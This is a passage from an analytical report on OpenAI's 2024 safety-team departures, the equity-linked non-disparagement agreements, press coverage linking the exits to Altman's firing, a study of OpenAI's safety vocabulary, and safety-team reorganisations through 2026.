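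IT Brew (2024) repeated Vox's suggestion that these terms might explain why Sutskever and Leike said so little at first. This is plausible for Sutskever but less so for Leike, who criticised the company in public three days after resigning, before OpenAI had released anyone from the terms. Either he had not signed them or he was willing to risk breaking them.

The agreements made a former employee's silence, or even praise, hard to interpret. They also led critics to speak anonymously. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs, their equity or both, and because they were unnamed, readers could not judge their motives or tell how independent their accounts were of one another.

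Altman said that he was embarrassed, had not known about the equity provision and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Days later, Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. Signing them makes his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he read the clause. The threat of losing equity could keep people quiet whether or not OpenAI carried it out.

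On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released most of them from the ban on criticizing the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), but not those whose agreements also barred the company from criticizing them. Senior people are probably more likely to negotiate such mutual agreements, so some of the best-informed former employees may have remained bound.

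### How news outlets linked the departures to the firing

Moon (2024) made the strongest connection in *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*, for Semafor, stating as fact in the opening sentence that Sutskever had joined an attempt to remove Altman "over safety concerns". Moon relied on other outlets for support, chiefly a report in The Information that Sutskever felt the company was moving too fast. Moon did not mention that two months earlier OpenAI had published WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason for Altman's removal.

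Quartz made almost no connection. It identified Sutskever as someone who had played a part in briefly ousting Altman, and left it at that.

Fortune's coverage changed over the week. On 15 May, Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, mentioned the Reuters report of a secret project and the popular question "What did Ilya see?", but observed that Sutskever's statement seemed to rule out safety as his reason for leaving. Two days later, Goldman and Kahn wrote, without giving a source, that safety had clearly been a point of contention among board members.

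Kahn's article of 21 May was the first of the three to offer new evidence. Five sources told him the team had more trouble getting compute after the November crisis. They said Sutskever never returned to work and had no part in directing the team after that month. Another source disagreed about the timing and said the shortage had existed from the start.

Kahn's reporting supports a connection between the firing and the later resignations, because the firing's aftermath cost Sutskever his influence and made his team easier to refuse. It does not show that the directors fired Altman over safety. Leike was not on the board, and the widely quoted parts of his posts do not mention the firing. Salib nevertheless argued that the resignations made it harder to see the board's action as ordinary corporate politics. He also wrote that the directors doubted Altman would share "safety-relevant information",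 although their announcement had complained about his candour in general and had not mentioned safety.

### OpenAI's public language

A loss of interest in safety at OpenAI might show in its publications. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 research publications, all from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, counted each concept by year, and used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings. They also read the items that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

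| Mentions in web articles | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The proportion was higher in the research publications (17.2%). Wilfley and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had absorbed ethics into a narrower, more technical vocabulary of safety and risk. They called this "ethics washing", meaning using ethical language for reputation without accepting real constraints.

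Mentions of safety peaked in 2024, the year OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, while mentions of alignment barely changed from the year before. This is equally consistent with a company that had reorganised its safety work and one that talked about safety more while spending less on it. The yearly figures are raw totals, so they would also rise if OpenAI published more. The counts can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. Mentions of "policy" surged in 2017 because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning, not because OpenAI had become interested in government. The researchers measured words, not spending or staffing, so the charge of ethics washing needs evidence from outside their data.

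### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI who had already left, but he had worked alongside many of these people. Later that year, OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned.

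In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. It has since disbanded that team as well and moved its seven members to other jobs, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

Outside criticism continued in June 2025, when two nonprofit watchdogs questioned OpenAI's commitment to safety in The OpenAI Files. Nolan (2025) reported that they drew on legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts, so much of the material overlapped with earlier reporting.

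A larger reorganisation followed in July 2026. Citing a Wired report, Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) first relayed the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* without asking the company for comment, then added the denial and acknowledged the omission. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says they all report to Jain, whom it now calls head of safety.

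In most of these changes OpenAI moved the staff to other teams, so it is hard to argue that it simply stopped doing safety work. But the changes also give critics good reason to doubt that a separate safety team can last there. Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture of catastrophic risk. Jain may be able to provide that overview, but will also need enough influence to secure computing power and delay a release, and an organisation chart does not show whether a head of safety has that influence.
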